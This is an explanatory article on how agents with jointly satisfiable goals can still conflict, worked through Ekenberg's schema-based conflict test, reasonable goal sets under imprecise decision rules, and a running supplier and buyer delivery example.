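# Conflicts from joint decisions among agents with consistent goals

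## What it means for agents with consistent goals to conflict

Agents with compatible goals can still conflict, because their outcomes depend on how they decide as well as on what they want. For example, two companies may both accept a delivery on either of two days, but one sends the truck on the first day and the other schedules its warehouse staff for the second. In *Reasonable Goals* (1996), Love Ekenberg described the general case for software agents that follow a decision rule. The same pattern appears in majority voting, in game theory and in traffic, where drivers and automated vehicles act on partial information.

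### Agents, goal sets and decision processes

An agent is anything that pursues goals by choosing actions, such as a person, a company, a robot or a program that books freight. Its goal set is the set of end states that would each satisfy it. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, give the example of a man who wants to get to work. He can drive, cycle, walk or call a taxi, and the resulting states differ slightly (his car may be at the office or at home), but every state in which he is at work belongs to his goal set. In their model, an agent either ends in its goal set or fails, with no partial success.

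Statements are consistent when they can all be true together. "The crate arrives on Monday" is consistent with "the crate arrives before noon" but not with "the crate first arrives on Tuesday". If an agent's requirements are inconsistent, its goal set is empty, since no end state meets all of them. The goals of several agents are jointly satisfiable when at least one outcome satisfies them all. For two agents with goal sets G₁ and G₂, this means the overlap G₁ ∩ G₂ contains at least one state.

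The decision process is whatever turns the agents' goals, estimates or votes into the actions taken. It may be a fixed rule, a ballot, or simply each agent choosing for itself. With these terms, three questions come apart:

1. Are each agent's own goals consistent?
2. Are the goals of all the agents jointly satisfiable?
3. Does the decision process bring the agents to an outcome that satisfies them all?

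Agents can reach an outcome acceptable to all of them only if one exists, and none exists if any agent's own goals are inconsistent. Even when each agent's goals are consistent, the agents may have no acceptable outcome in common, or they may have one and fail to reach it. *Computational Conflicts*, a chapter on detecting conflicts between agents over time, similarly distinguishes conflicts within an agent from conflicts between agents, which may come from the agents' specifications or from the protocols that govern their interaction.

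### The supplier and the buyer

Suppose a supplier can deliver a crate on Monday or Tuesday, and a buyer can receive it on either day. Either day would satisfy both, but they succeed only if they choose the same day.

| | Buyer receives on Monday | Buyer receives on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier delivers on Monday** | both succeed | both fail |
| **Supplier delivers on Tuesday** | both fail | both succeed |

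Each company's own goals are consistent, and two of the four outcomes satisfy both companies. They could reach one of those two by agreeing on a day over the phone. But suppose that each company runs its own planning program, and that the supplier's program ranks Tuesday first while the buyer's ranks Monday first. Each company then picks a day it accepts, but the same crate cannot be delivered on Tuesday and received on Monday. Staff wait at the dock on Monday for nothing, and on Tuesday the driver finds it closed. The companies could fix this by agreeing on a day, and neither would have to give up a goal.

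Game theorists call such a situation a coordination problem, meaning that agents can coordinate their actions for mutual benefit in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to meet for dinner and are indifferent between two restaurants, Luigi's and Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they choose the same restaurant and 0 otherwise, the same payoffs as in the table above. *Rationality, coordination, and convention* (1990) argues that philosophers have often overestimated what rationality can achieve in such problems, because rational agents will not necessarily reach even an outcome that they all most prefer, and a successful precedent does not help. They may need commitments like those that agreements create.

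### Conflict as an empty set of agreements

Research on negotiating programs in the early 1990s assumed that agents could make agreements, and defined conflict as a situation in which no agreement was worth making. Ekenberg cites *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1991) for this view. The paper divides encounters between agents into cooperative, compromise and conflict interactions. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's paper on state oriented domains gives the full definitions.

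A deal between two agents is a joint plan that moves the world from its initial state into G₁ ∩ G₂, and it may include a lottery over which agent takes which role. An agent's utility from a deal is what it would have spent to reach its goal alone, minus what it expects to spend under the deal. The negotiation set contains every deal that gives neither agent negative utility and that can't be replaced by another deal that is better for one agent without being worse for the other. The agents are in conflict if this set is empty.

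Zlotkin and Rosenschein list three reasons two agents may fail to find a plan that satisfies both. Their goals may contradict each other, so that no state satisfies both. Such a state may exist, but no available sequence of actions leads to it. Or the agents could reach it, but only with more work than they are willing to do. Agents therefore cannot reach an agreement unless their goals are jointly satisfiable, and even then they may fail to reach one.

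One example of prohibitive cost uses blocks stacked in numbered slots on a table, where picking up a block and putting it down each cost 1. A white block stands in slot 1 and a black block in slot 2. One agent wants the white block in slot 2 but not directly on the table, and the other wants the black block in slot 1, also not directly on the table. Acting alone, each agent could achieve its goal at a cost of 2 by moving its block on top of the other. To achieve both goals, they must first bring in two gray blocks as bases, and the lowest-cost plan costs 8 in total. The agents can therefore reach a state that satisfies both, but no deal leaves both at least as well off as acting alone.

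A deal provably exists exactly when some joint plan into G₁ ∩ G₂ meets two conditions: the total cost of its two roles is no more than the sum of the agents' stand-alone costs, and the lower-cost role costs no more than the smaller stand-alone cost. The blocks example fails the first condition because the roles cost 8 in total, which is more than the stand-alone sum of 2 + 2.

That verdict depends on the baseline. Zlotkin and Rosenschein then replace the stand-alone cost with the goal's worth, the highest cost an agent would accept to achieve it. Suppose the first agent's goal is worth 3 to it and the second agent's goal is worth 6. The best joint plan has one role that costs 2 and one that costs 6, so the total cost of 8 is less than the goals' combined worth of 9. A lottery that gives the first agent the lower-cost role with probability 7/8 leaves it with an expected cost of 2.5 and the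 second agent with an expected cost of 5.5, so each gains half a unit. The conflict is gone, although the blocks and goals are unchanged. *Cooperation and Conflict Resolution via Negotiation Among Autonomous Agents in Noncooperative Domains* (1991) presents this redefinition of utility as a way to increase the number of situations with a cooperative solution.

By this standard the supplier and the buyer are not in conflict, provided that each finds a successful delivery worth its cost, because they could agree on Monday or on Tuesday. But the negotiation model largely assumes that they would reach agreement, since its agents bargain over joint plans and their designers make them keep public commitments. The paper's example of a couple with one car shows how much depends on these assumptions. The best plan for the husband alone is to take the car to work, and the same is true for his wife.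 They cannot carry out both plans, but a joint plan in which he drops her off and drives on would satisfy both. Even agents that bargain do not always achieve every goal. Zlotkin and Rosenschein show that in some borderline cases both agents may prefer a partial agreement to an available one that would achieve all their goals.

### Compatible goals that the agents never reach

Each of Ekenberg's agents is a process, much like a flowchart, with nodes where a decision rule selects the next step. The agent always follows the rule. Other agents can contribute estimates of how useful each step would be, but they do not bargain over a final state. The rule compares the options at one node of one process, not the end states of the whole group.

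Under these conditions, Ekenberg observes, agents whose goal sets have compatible parts "may nevertheless always terminate in states that are in conflict". (Ekenberg calls such goals consistent; this section calls them jointly satisfiable.) The word "always" is important. Two people who guess at a restaurant will sometimes meet by luck, but if a rule sends the supplier to Tuesday and the buyer to Monday, they will miss each other every time until someone changes the rule or the estimates it uses.

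Agents with consistent goals can conflict because they may have to abandon a path to a goal if its utility is too low in a particular environment or its chance of success falls below a security threshold. An analyst looking at the whole system can see that the goals are compatible, even though the agents have no permitted way to reach them. Ekenberg (2000), in *The logic of conflicts between decision making agents*, repeats the observation in almost the same words. The claim concerns what can happen and implies nothing about how often real systems behave this way.

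Ekenberg summarizes the older view as one in which conflict means that the agents' ultimate goals are incompatible. This is a little unfair to Zlotkin and Rosenschein, whose blocks example already has compatible goals and no deal. In that example, though, no agreement would leave both agents as well off as acting alone, whereas the supplier and the buyer would each gain from either of two agreements but reach neither. Ekenberg's formal test for conflict, which compares the agents' specifications state by state, can be applied to the goals that the agents can still achieve under the decision rule.

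### Plain clashes of goals

This does not apply to two agents that each need sole use of the only copy of a resource at the same time. Their goal sets do not overlap, so no rule, vote or negotiation can satisfy both. In *Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning*, Damm, Fränzle and colleagues (2019) say that two fully informed agents conflict when each could achieve its goals if the other did as it asked, but they cannot achieve all their goals together. Their example is competition for one resource.

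Agents can describe what they want in the same words but prefer different outcomes, which makes their conflict easy to mistake for a shared goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI systems can fail, contrasts two agents that both want a prize only one can win with two teammates who have the same preferences over outcomes because they win a prize together or not at all.

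Scarcity alone does not make goals clash either. In one of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, three agents share a resource that two can use at once. Two agents need it for two units of time and the other needs it for three. All three can finish, but one must wait two units, and they may disagree about which one. This counts as a clash of goals only if each agent's goal includes finishing without delay.

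Current writing on AI often reserves the word "conflict" for agents with different objectives. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses "miscoordination" for failures among agents with the same objective, as when some drivers keep left and others keep right although everyone wants to avoid a crash. By this usage, the supplier and the buyer miscoordinate if they are indifferent between the days, but their missed delivery is a conflict if each somewhat prefers a different day. In Ekenberg's sense, the missed delivery is a conflict in both cases, because the end states are incompatible whatever the agents' motives.

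Whether a failure is called miscoordination or conflict affects the choice of remedy. *Institutional AI* (2026) treats miscoordination as a "proper failure" to reach objectives, which shared standards and better error handling can reduce, and treats conflict as a consequence of the agents' incentives. The supplier and the buyer fit this division poorly. Even if they prefer different days, both would rather choose the same day than different ones, so a shared calendar could prevent the failure without changing their incentives.

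### Where the conflict enters

Four ways of deciding can each produce an outcome that conflicts with the agents' goals. When a rule settles each choice, as in Ekenberg's model, conflict arises if the rule excludes the options that lead to compatible end states. When agents vote, majorities on separate issues can add up to an outcome that satisfies no voter, even if every voter's goal is consistent, as Novaro, Grandi and colleagues prove in *Goal-Based Collective Decisions*. When agents choose separately, each controls only part of the outcome, as *Equilibrium Refinement through Negotiation in Binary Voting* (2014) describes for games with logical goals, and conflict arises from the combination of their choices. When agents act on beliefs, conflict arises from missing or mistaken information, and Damm and colleagues give traffic cases in which one car can remove the conflict by reporting its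 speed.

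## Comparing two agents' specifications

Before attributing a conflict to how agents decide, an analyst has to know whether their specifications are compatible. Ekenberg's test for this comes from database design. In *Conflictfreeness as a basis for schema integration*, Ekenberg and Johannesson (1995) asked when designers can merge two database schemas (formal descriptions of what each database may contain) without losing anything that either could represent. Their condition was that the rules of one schema, together with statements linking the two, must not restrict the other. A year later, Ekenberg applied the same condition to software agents.

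### Writing an agent as a schema

The method starts from agents already specified as processes, meaning algorithms. Ekenberg's examples use SDL, a graphical specification language from telecommunications. In an SDL chart, an oval represents a state, a notched box receives a signal, a pointed box sends one, and a diamond represents a decision. The supplier's program from the earlier example would begin at an oval, where it waits for an order. The order would lead to a diamond that tests a variable, such as whether a truck is free on Monday, and the two branches would end in ovals for a Monday and a Tuesday delivery.

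Charts like this are hard to check mechanically. According to the thesis *Mapping and integration of schema representations of component specefications*, process languages tend to produce state spaces that are infinite, intractable or irregular, so they can't be searched exhaustively. Sound specifications can also give unreliable results when designers combine them. The thesis therefore gives a method for translating SDL into first-order logic, where an analyst can work with finite spaces.

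The translation produces a schema with two parts. The static part, R, is a finite set of formulas that every state of the agent must satisfy. The event rules, ER, describe how the agent can move from one state to another. A state is a list that marks every basic fact true or false and agrees with R (Ekenberg calls such a list a diagram). The schema can be drawn as a directed graph, with a dot for each state and an arrow for each event.

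The supplier's schema needs only one predicate, Delivered(d), where d is Monday or Tuesday, and one static formula:

¬(Delivered(Monday) ∧ Delivered(Tuesday))

The two facts can be true or false in four combinations, and the formula excludes the one in which the crate is delivered on both days. That leaves three states: not delivered, delivered Monday and delivered Tuesday. Two event rules lead from the first state to the other two. The buyer's schema has the same structure, with Received(d) in place of Delivered(d).

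### Linking the two vocabularies

So far nothing connects the two schemas. "Delivered" and "received" are different words, and as far as the logic is concerned, a crate delivered on Monday could be received on Tuesday or never. A correspondence assertion supplies the missing link. Ekenberg gives it the form

∀x (p(x) ↔ F(x))

where p is a predicate from the second agent's language and F(x) is a formula in the first agent's language. With the supplier as the first agent and the buyer as the second, the assertion is ∀d (Received(d) ↔ Delivered(d)): the buyer receives the crate on a given day exactly when the supplier delivers it on that day.

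F can be more complicated than a single predicate. If the buyer's program records only that the crate has arrived, the assertion becomes Arrived ↔ (Delivered(Monday) ∨ Delivered(Tuesday)). The two agents can then describe the same events in different detail without rewriting either schema. Ekenberg considers this simpler and easier to understand than the traditional approach, which restructures the schemas.

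To compare two specifications, the analyst translates each one into a schema and examines it separately, then merges the two schemas, adds the assertions, and checks the result for static and dynamic consistency.

Whether the two specifications conflict depends heavily on the assertions. Suppose the supplier's program marks a crate as delivered when it leaves the warehouse, and the truck takes a night to reach the buyer. The correct assertions are then Received(Tuesday) ↔ Delivered(Monday) and Received(Wednesday) ↔ Delivered(Tuesday). If the buyer cannot receive anything on Wednesday, the supplier's Tuesday state no longer fits any state of the buyer, although neither agent's rules about its own working days have changed. An analyst who leaves out the assertions will find no conflict between any two consistent schemas, because there is nothing for their states to violate. Ekenberg therefore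 defines conflict only "with respect to" a given set of assertions.

### The definition of conflict-free

Let D₁ and D₂ be the sets of states of the first and second agents, and let IA be the set of assertions. A state σ of the first agent fits a state τ of the second, written σRτ, if σ and τ together satisfy IA. The two agents are conflict-free with respect to IA exactly when

∀σ ∈ D₁ ∃τ ∈ D₂ such that σRτ.

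In words, for every state of the first agent, there is a state of the second such that the two together satisfy the assertions. If any state of the first agent has no such counterpart, the agents are in conflict.

The supplier and the buyer have three states each, which makes nine pairs. Only three pairs are consistent with the original assertion that delivery and receipt fall on the same day: not delivered with not received, delivered Monday with received Monday, and delivered Tuesday with received Tuesday. Since each of the supplier's states appears in one of these pairs, the agents are conflict-free. In the journal version, Ekenberg writes that such a system "does not restrict the individual agents".

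The definition works for any two sets of states and any relation between them, so an analyst can limit the comparison to the states that matter. Ekenberg suggests that in some cases only states containing an agent's ultimate goals need to be considered. A mismatch between two intermediate states may be harmless, but one involving ultimate goals may be what Ekenberg calls a real conflict. For the supplier and the buyer, this drops the states in which nothing has happened yet and leaves two goal states on each side. Each delivery day still has a matching receipt day.

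### Why the order of the agents matters

Suppose the buyer could also receive the crate on Wednesday, a day on which the supplier never delivers. With the supplier as the first agent, the two are still conflict-free, because the supplier's Monday and Tuesday states still have matching buyer states. With the buyer first, the test fails because the supplier has no Wednesday delivery state to match the buyer's Wednesday receipt. Whether the test finds a conflict therefore depends on which agent comes first, even when the agents and the assertion linking them stay the same.

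Ekenberg's formal definition of conflict covers only restrictions that the second agent places on the first, so an analyst who wants to protect both agents has to run the test twice, once in each order. The informal explanation can mislead on this point. It describes two schemas as in conflict if one of them, together with the assertions, restricts the other, which sounds as though a restriction in either direction would count.

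It is also debatable whether the buyer's loss of Wednesday is a conflict. The test's strictness makes sense for databases, where excluding even one state means that the merged database can no longer hold some record that the original could. But an agent may be satisfied by any one of several end states. The buyer can't get its crate on Wednesday if it deals with this supplier, but it can still get it on Monday or Tuesday. For agents, then, a failed test shows that one of them has lost an option, but not necessarily that it can no longer reach its goal.

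### A weaker and a stronger condition

Comparing the definition with a weaker and a stronger condition shows how much it leaves open, though Ekenberg does not rank it against alternatives. Here all three apply to goal sets, with G₁ for the supplier and G₂ for the buyer, and the only days are again Monday and Tuesday.

| Condition | In symbols | Supplier and buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Some pair of goals fits | ∃σ ∈ G₁ ∃τ ∈ G₂: σRτ | holds (Monday with Monday) |
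| Every goal of the first agent has a partner (conflict-free) | ∀σ ∈ G₁ ∃τ ∈ G₂: σRτ | holds (Monday with Monday, Tuesday with Tuesday) |
| Every pair of goals fits | ∀σ ∈ G₁ ∀τ ∈ G₂: σRτ | fails (Tuesday delivery, Monday receipt) |

The weakest condition requires the goals to be jointly satisfiable, even when the agents describe the world in different terms. Agents can meet it and still fail Ekenberg's test. If the supplier were also willing to deliver on Saturday, when the buyer is closed, that goal would have no counterpart among the buyer's goals. The test would then classify the agents as in conflict, even though two days would still suit both.

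If both goal sets are nonempty, the strongest condition implies the middle one, and the middle one implies the weakest. These implications can fail when a goal set is empty. If the supplier's requirements contradicted each other, it would have no goal states, and the statement that each of its goals has a partner would be vacuously true. The pair would then count as conflict-free even though the supplier could never succeed. This is a good reason to examine each schema separately before merging them.

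Few pairs of agents with real choices will meet the strongest condition. When the assertions define every predicate of the second agent in terms of the first, the first agent's state determines every fact about the second. Each delivery day then fits at most one receipt state, so every pair of goal states can fit only if the buyer has a single goal state. A buyer would qualify if it staffed its dock on both days and recorded only that the crate had arrived. Its one goal state would fit a delivery on either day, so it would have nothing to coordinate with the supplier.

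The original buyer does need to coordinate with the supplier, because Ekenberg's condition guarantees a matching receipt day for each delivery day, but a different one each time. The buyer can choose the matching day if it learns the delivery day before it books its staff. If the two programs choose separately, each can pick a good goal and the two goals can still be incompatible. Only the strongest condition rules that out whatever the agents choose. The supplier and the buyer could therefore pass Ekenberg's test and still choose incompatible days every week because of how their programs pick a day.

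### Conflicts in states and in transitions

The definition above is static because it concerns how the facts that hold for one agent limit those that can hold for another, and ignores how either agent gets from one state to the next. A dynamic conflict involves these transitions. Ekenberg's *Reasonable Goals* gives an exact definition only for the static case and notes that the framework extends similarly to the dynamic case.

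A small change to the example shows why the static check is not enough. Suppose both programs also record their plans. In the supplier's program, Booked(d) means it has booked a truck for day d, and in the buyer's, Staffed(d) means it has assigned dock workers for day d. The assertion is ∀d (Staffed(d) ↔ Booked(d)). The supplier's event rules allow it to move a booking from Monday to Tuesday, but the buyer's rules include no event that changes the rota once it is posted.

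Every booking still has a matching rota, so the static test finds no conflict. But if both agents have settled on Monday and the supplier then moves its truck to Tuesday, the buyer cannot switch to a matching rota, even though it could have chosen one at the start.

Timing causes a further difficulty. If the supplier's program logs the delivery at 9:00 and the buyer's logs the receipt at 9:05, the assertion linking the two facts is false for five minutes if read strictly, though nobody would call that a conflict. The assertion would describe the arrangement better if it linked the logging of a delivery to the logging of a receipt, rather than linking the states at every instant.

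### Later work on the method

In *Detecting Temporal Conflicts in Integrated Agent Specifications*, Davies, Ekenberg and Johannesson (2000) used a model, based on a first-order action logic, in which assertions can relate either static or dynamic properties. These assertions act as protocols for the system, which an analyst can examine in relation to time. Two agents can therefore conflict at some times and not at others. For example, a buyer that closes its dock every August would conflict with the supplier only in that month.

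When the supplier delivers on Saturday to a closed dock, the conflict comes from the specifications. A protocol would instead cause the conflict if one rule required the buyer to confirm each delivery before the truck leaves and another required the truck to leave before the buyer confirms. The crate would then never move, even if the supplier could deliver and the buyer could receive on the chosen day.

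Boeva and Ekenberg returned to the subject in *A transition logic for schemata conflicts* (2004). The static definition of 1996 ignores likelihood, so a state without a partner counts as a conflict whether the agent enters it every week or almost never. One possible extension would give each event a probability range. A designer could then put the chance of a Saturday delivery between 0.01 and 0.03, for example, and decide whether such a rare mismatch matters.

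The method has also been used in practice. *Agent metaphors for analysing telematic services* (Davies and Ekenberg, 1998) describes work commissioned by Telia Research, part of the Swedish telephone company. The implementation was used to detect interference with Telia's public services. Telephone services suit this kind of analysis because each can work properly alone and still undermine another. For example, a customer might bar calls from a home phone to an expensive number but still be connected to it by calling a friend's phone that forwards its calls there. Neither service is faulty, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem.

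### What the schemas leave out

Ekenberg's approach leaves out beliefs, intentions, free will, wants and consciousness because designers can often write substantial parts of a multi-agent system as processes. An analyst can study a process without considering what the agent has in mind. The model includes goals only as end states that the process may reach, so a schema does not record how strongly the supplier prefers Tuesday.

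This may be a fair description of a program that books freight, but it is less adequate when agents act on what they expect of each other. A designer could add a predicate such as ExpectsTuesday to the supplier's schema, but the logic would treat it like any other fact. Without further rules, the expectation would not depend on the evidence, and the supplier would not have to revise it when the buyer announced a different day.

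The comparison also omits the agents' decision rules, which matters even for simple programs. A schema contains every state its rules allow, including states the agent would never choose to enter. If the buyer's program always ranks Monday first, its Tuesday state still matches the supplier's Tuesday delivery, so the comparison finds no conflict even though the buyer would never choose Tuesday. Ekenberg calls the earlier checks "a bit too weak" for this reason and proposes comparing only the agents' reasonable goal sets, which contain the goals each agent can reach while following its decision rule.

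## How a decision rule can exclude the compatible goals

*Reasonable Goals* gives a procedure for finding the goals that an agent can reach under its decision rule. The analyst follows the agent's flowchart from the start, removes every branch that the rule forbids, and keeps the goals that the agent can still reach.

### From a decision node to an expected value

At an ordinary decision node in the flowchart, the value of a variable determines which branch the process takes. Ekenberg adds a second kind of node, where the agent evaluates each outgoing branch as an option and applies a decision rule to the results. The buyer's program has such a node for staffing the dock on Monday or Tuesday, and the supplier's has one for sending the truck on Monday or Tuesday.

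The evaluation uses an information frame, which holds the agents' opinions about the options at that node. Agents rarely know exact utilities, so they can give ranges and comparisons instead. In Ekenberg's example, an agent puts the utility of the first option between 0.10 and 0.30, the second between 0.25 and 0.60, and the third between 0.45 and 0.60, and states that the second is at least 0.15 better than the first. Agents may also rate options in another agent's process, so the supplier can rate how useful it would be for the buyer to staff its dock on Tuesday.

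The frame also gives each agent a credibility between 0 and 1, which measures how well the agent estimates utilities. This too may be a range or a comparison, such as "agent 2 is at least as credible as agent 1". The full model also includes reliabilities, which measure how well an agent judges the credibility of others, but Ekenberg leaves them out of the formal definitions for simplicity.

The expected value of an option is the sum of the agents' utility estimates, each weighted by that agent's credibility:

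E(i) = c₁uᵢ₁ + c₂uᵢ₂ + … + cₙuᵢₙ

Here cⱼ is the credibility of agent j, uᵢⱼ is the utility of option i in agent j's opinion, and the credibilities sum to 1. The expected value is a weighted average of opinions, because the weights measure trust in whoever made the estimate, not the probabilities of outcomes as in most of decision theory. Because the credibilities and utilities may be ranges, the expected value is usually a range too.

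### Admissible options and reasonable goals

One option is at least as good as another if its expected value is at least as high for every set of numbers that the frame allows. It is better if its expected value is also higher for at least one such set. An option is admissible if no other option is better.

If the agent in Ekenberg's example were the only one with any weight, the first of its three options would be inadmissible, since the second option's utility is always at least 0.15 higher. The utility ranges of these two options would not be enough to rule out the first, because they overlap between 0.25 and 0.30. The second and third options are both admissible, since either could have the higher utility.

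This rule always leaves at least one option, because there are finitely many options and "better than" cannot be circular. If a frame contradicts itself, no numbers satisfy it. No option can then be strictly higher than another for at least one set of numbers, so every option counts as admissible. Ekenberg warns that assessments from different sources may be inconsistent, so an analyst should check the frame for contradictions before relying on what it permits.

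A state is reasonable if the agent can reach it from its starting point by taking only admissible options. The reasonable goal set contains the agent's ultimate goals that are also reasonable states.

Since the rule works node by node, a decision about something else can remove a goal. Suppose the supplier first chooses between a truck and a train, and the train runs only on Tuesdays. If the train is the only admissible option, Monday drops out of the supplier's reasonable goal set even though the supplier never compared Monday with Tuesday at any node.

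Ekenberg assumes that the agents are "benevolent", meaning only that they always obey the decision reached at a node. They need not care about each other's goals. The procedure depends on this assumption because an agent that could overrule its own node could still reach goals that the analyst had removed. A scheduling program usually meets the assumption, but a warehouse manager who sees a truck outside on Tuesday may open the dock anyway.

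The final step repeats the conflict test on the smaller sets. The agents are conflict-free if every reasonable goal of the first agent is compatible with at least one reasonable goal of the second.

### How the supplier and the buyer lose both days

The numbers in the following example are hypothetical and do not come from Ekenberg. At the buyer's node, the information frame looks like this:

| | Receive on Monday | Receive on Tuesday | Weight |
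|---|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's estimate** | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| **Supplier's estimate** | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.3 |

Let w be the weight of the buyer's estimates, so that the supplier's have weight 1 − w. Monday's lead over Tuesday is smallest when the buyer rates the days 0.6 and 0.4 and the supplier rates them 0.3 and 0.6:

smallest lead = 0.2w − 0.3(1 − w) = 0.5w − 0.3

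At w = 0.7 this is 0.05, and it grows as w increases. The largest lead comes from the opposite ends of the ranges:

largest lead = 0.6w − 0.1(1 − w) = 0.7w − 0.1

At w = 0.8, the difference is 0.46. Monday is therefore worth between 0.05 and 0.46 more than Tuesday whichever numbers are right, so Tuesday is inadmissible.

At the supplier's node, the roles are reversed, and the supplier's estimates carry a weight of 0.7 to 0.8. The supplier rates sending the truck on Tuesday at 0.6 to 0.8 and on Monday at 0.2 to 0.4. The buyer rates Tuesday at 0.3 to 0.4 and Monday at 0.5 to 0.6. By the same arithmetic, Monday is inadmissible.

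At the start, both companies accepted both days, and each delivery day had a matching receipt day. The supplier's rule then excluded Monday and the buyer's excluded Tuesday, so the supplier's only reasonable goal is now a Tuesday delivery and the buyer's is a Monday receipt. The test fails in either order. Neither program malfunctioned, and both took some account of the other company's opinion, but the planned delivery and receipt will fall on different days every week.

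The conflict is possible because each node has its own frame. If the supplier's node used the buyer's table, with "deliver" in place of "receive", both nodes would keep only Monday and the crate would arrive. Ekenberg's model does not require options at different nodes to be related in this way, and leaves any such requirement to the designer of each system.

### How much weight the buyer gives the supplier

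Now suppose w is a single number that the buyer's designer can change, while the supplier's node stays the same. Monday excludes Tuesday if Monday's smallest lead is not negative, which requires w to be at least 0.6. Tuesday excludes Monday if Monday's largest lead is not positive, which requires w to be at most 1/7. Between these values, both days are admissible.

| Weight of the buyer's estimates | Buyer's reasonable goals | Test with supplier first | Test with buyer first | Result |
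|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or more | Monday | fails | fails | they always miss each other |
| between 1/7 and 0.6 | Monday, Tuesday | passes | fails | they may miss each other |
| 1/7 or less | Tuesday | passes | passes | they always meet |

The buyer can be certain of meeting the truck only if it gives the supplier's estimates at least six times the weight of its own and the supplier does not do the same in return. If each company gave its own estimates a weight of 1/7 or less at its own node, the buyer would keep only Tuesday and the supplier only Monday, so they would miss each other again with the days swapped.

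In the middle range, the test passes when it starts with the supplier, because the supplier's only goal, Tuesday, matches one of the buyer's two. But the buyer may still pick Monday, since its rule permits either day and the definition of an admissible option gives no way to choose between them. The test fails when it starts with the buyer, because a Monday receipt has no matching delivery. If the supplier's weight at its own node were also in the middle range, each company would keep both days, as in the original comparison. The test would then pass in both orders, but the companies could choose different days.

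Ekenberg describes reasonable states as ones that the agents can be expected to reach eventually, but the definition requires only that some permitted path leads to the state. For example, a buyer with a weight of 0.5 has Tuesday among its reasonable goals but might never choose it.

Cases like this may be common. Danielson (2023), in *Foundations of Computational Decision Analysis*, observes that imprecise estimates often make the expected values of options overlap, which leaves too many options admissible. If the estimates are too vague to rule out any option, the reasonable goal sets contain every goal that the agents' flowcharts let them reach, and the second test gives the same result as the first.

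### Removing goals from one side or the other

Limiting the comparison to reasonable goals can make the test easier or harder to pass, depending on which agent's goals are excluded. The test requires each of the first agent's goals to have a match among the second agent's goals. Excluding one of the first agent's goals doesn't affect the other matches, so a pair that passed before will still pass. But excluding one of the second agent's goals can make a pair fail, because that goal may have been the only match for one of the first agent's goals.

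With the supplier first and both days open to both companies, the test passes. If the supplier's rule excludes Monday, the test still passes, because a Tuesday delivery matches a Tuesday receipt. If the buyer's rule then excludes Tuesday, the test fails, because the supplier's one remaining goal doesn't match any of the buyer's remaining goals.

The smaller sets can also remove a false alarm. For example, a supplier and buyer may fail as a pair because the supplier is willing to deliver on Saturday, when the buyer is closed. If Saturday is inadmissible at the supplier's node because weekend drivers cost too much, Saturday no longer counts against the pair.

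The test can also pass when the first agent has no reasonable goals left. Suppose the supplier's node has a third option, postponing the order, which is better than delivering on either day. Postponing is then admissible but satisfies none of the supplier's goals, so the supplier has no reasonable goal. With the supplier first, the test passes trivially because its set of reasonable goals is empty, even though the crate never leaves the warehouse. With the buyer first, the test fails as long as the buyer has at least one reasonable goal. If postponing is also best for the buyer's program, the test passes whichever agent comes first. An analyst therefore has to check separately that neither set is empty.

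The definition is also limited because it compares states instead of goals. Ekenberg notes that it ignores that several states may contain the same goal. For example, the crate might arrive on Tuesday by truck in one of the supplier's states and on Tuesday by train in another. If the buyer's dock can only unload trucks, the train state is not compatible with any of the buyer's states and the test fails, although the supplier can still achieve its goal of a Tuesday delivery by truck.

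### Other decision rules

The procedure works with any decision rule, and Ekenberg allows different nodes to use different rules or several rules in order of priority. The same estimates can lead to a conflict under one rule and not under another.

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares five rules using a coin whose chance of landing heads is somewhere between 28% and 70%. An agent can choose one of six bets:

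| Bet | Gain on heads | Gain on tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 |

The rules keep different bets:

| Rule | An option stays if | Bets kept |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | its lowest expected gain is the highest of any option's | 5 |
| Maximax | its highest expected gain is the highest of any option's | 2 |
| E-admissibility | it has the highest expected gain for at least one allowed probability | 1, 2, 3 |
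| Maximality | no other option has a higher expected gain for every allowed probability | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| Interval dominance | no other option's lowest expected gain exceeds its highest | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |

Ekenberg's admissible options are closest to maximality, since both rules compare options in pairs across all the allowed numbers. (Troffaes uses "admissible" for a weaker condition, which all six bets meet.) Bet 5 shows a weakness of comparing in pairs. Whatever the probability of heads, either bet 2 or bet 3 has a higher expected gain than bet 5, but neither beats it over the whole range, so bet 5 is kept. Yet an agent that chose at random, with a 20% chance of bet 2 and an 80% chance of bet 3, would have an expected gain of 2.4 whatever the probability of heads, which is more than bet 5 offers. Troffaes therefore doubts that bet 5 should count as optimal.

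In the delivery example, an agent's reasonable goal set may therefore contain a day that is not the best choice under any single set of estimates. If that day were the only one compatible with one of the other agent's goals, the test would pass because of an option the agent had little reason to take. This cannot happen when Monday and Tuesday are the only options because, as Troffaes shows, maximality and E-admissibility agree when there are only two.

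The philosopher Isaac Levi defined E-admissibility, and Danielson objects that Levi's theory allows the ranking of two options to change when someone adds a third. Under Ekenberg's rule, the comparison between two options depends only on the estimates for those two.

Maximin and maximax usually select a single option, so they would remove the uncertainty in the middle range of the buyer's weights. At w = 0.5, Monday's expected value lies between 0.45 and 0.60 and Tuesday's between 0.35 and 0.50. Monday has both the higher minimum and the higher maximum, so both rules choose it, and the buyer misses the Tuesday truck. Ekenberg's rule kept both days under the same estimates, and the test passed with the supplier first. The analyst therefore has to model the rule the program uses, since a more permissive one can hide the conflict.

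### Thresholds for risk

Some rules exclude an option because it is too risky, however well it compares with the others. Ekenberg, Danielson and Boman (1997), in *Imposing security constraints on agent-based decision support*, argue that maximizing expected utility is not always the most rational rule, since an agent may want to rule out strategies that exceed certain risk thresholds. Danielson describes a version defined by the lowest value the agent can tolerate and the highest acceptable probability of falling below it.

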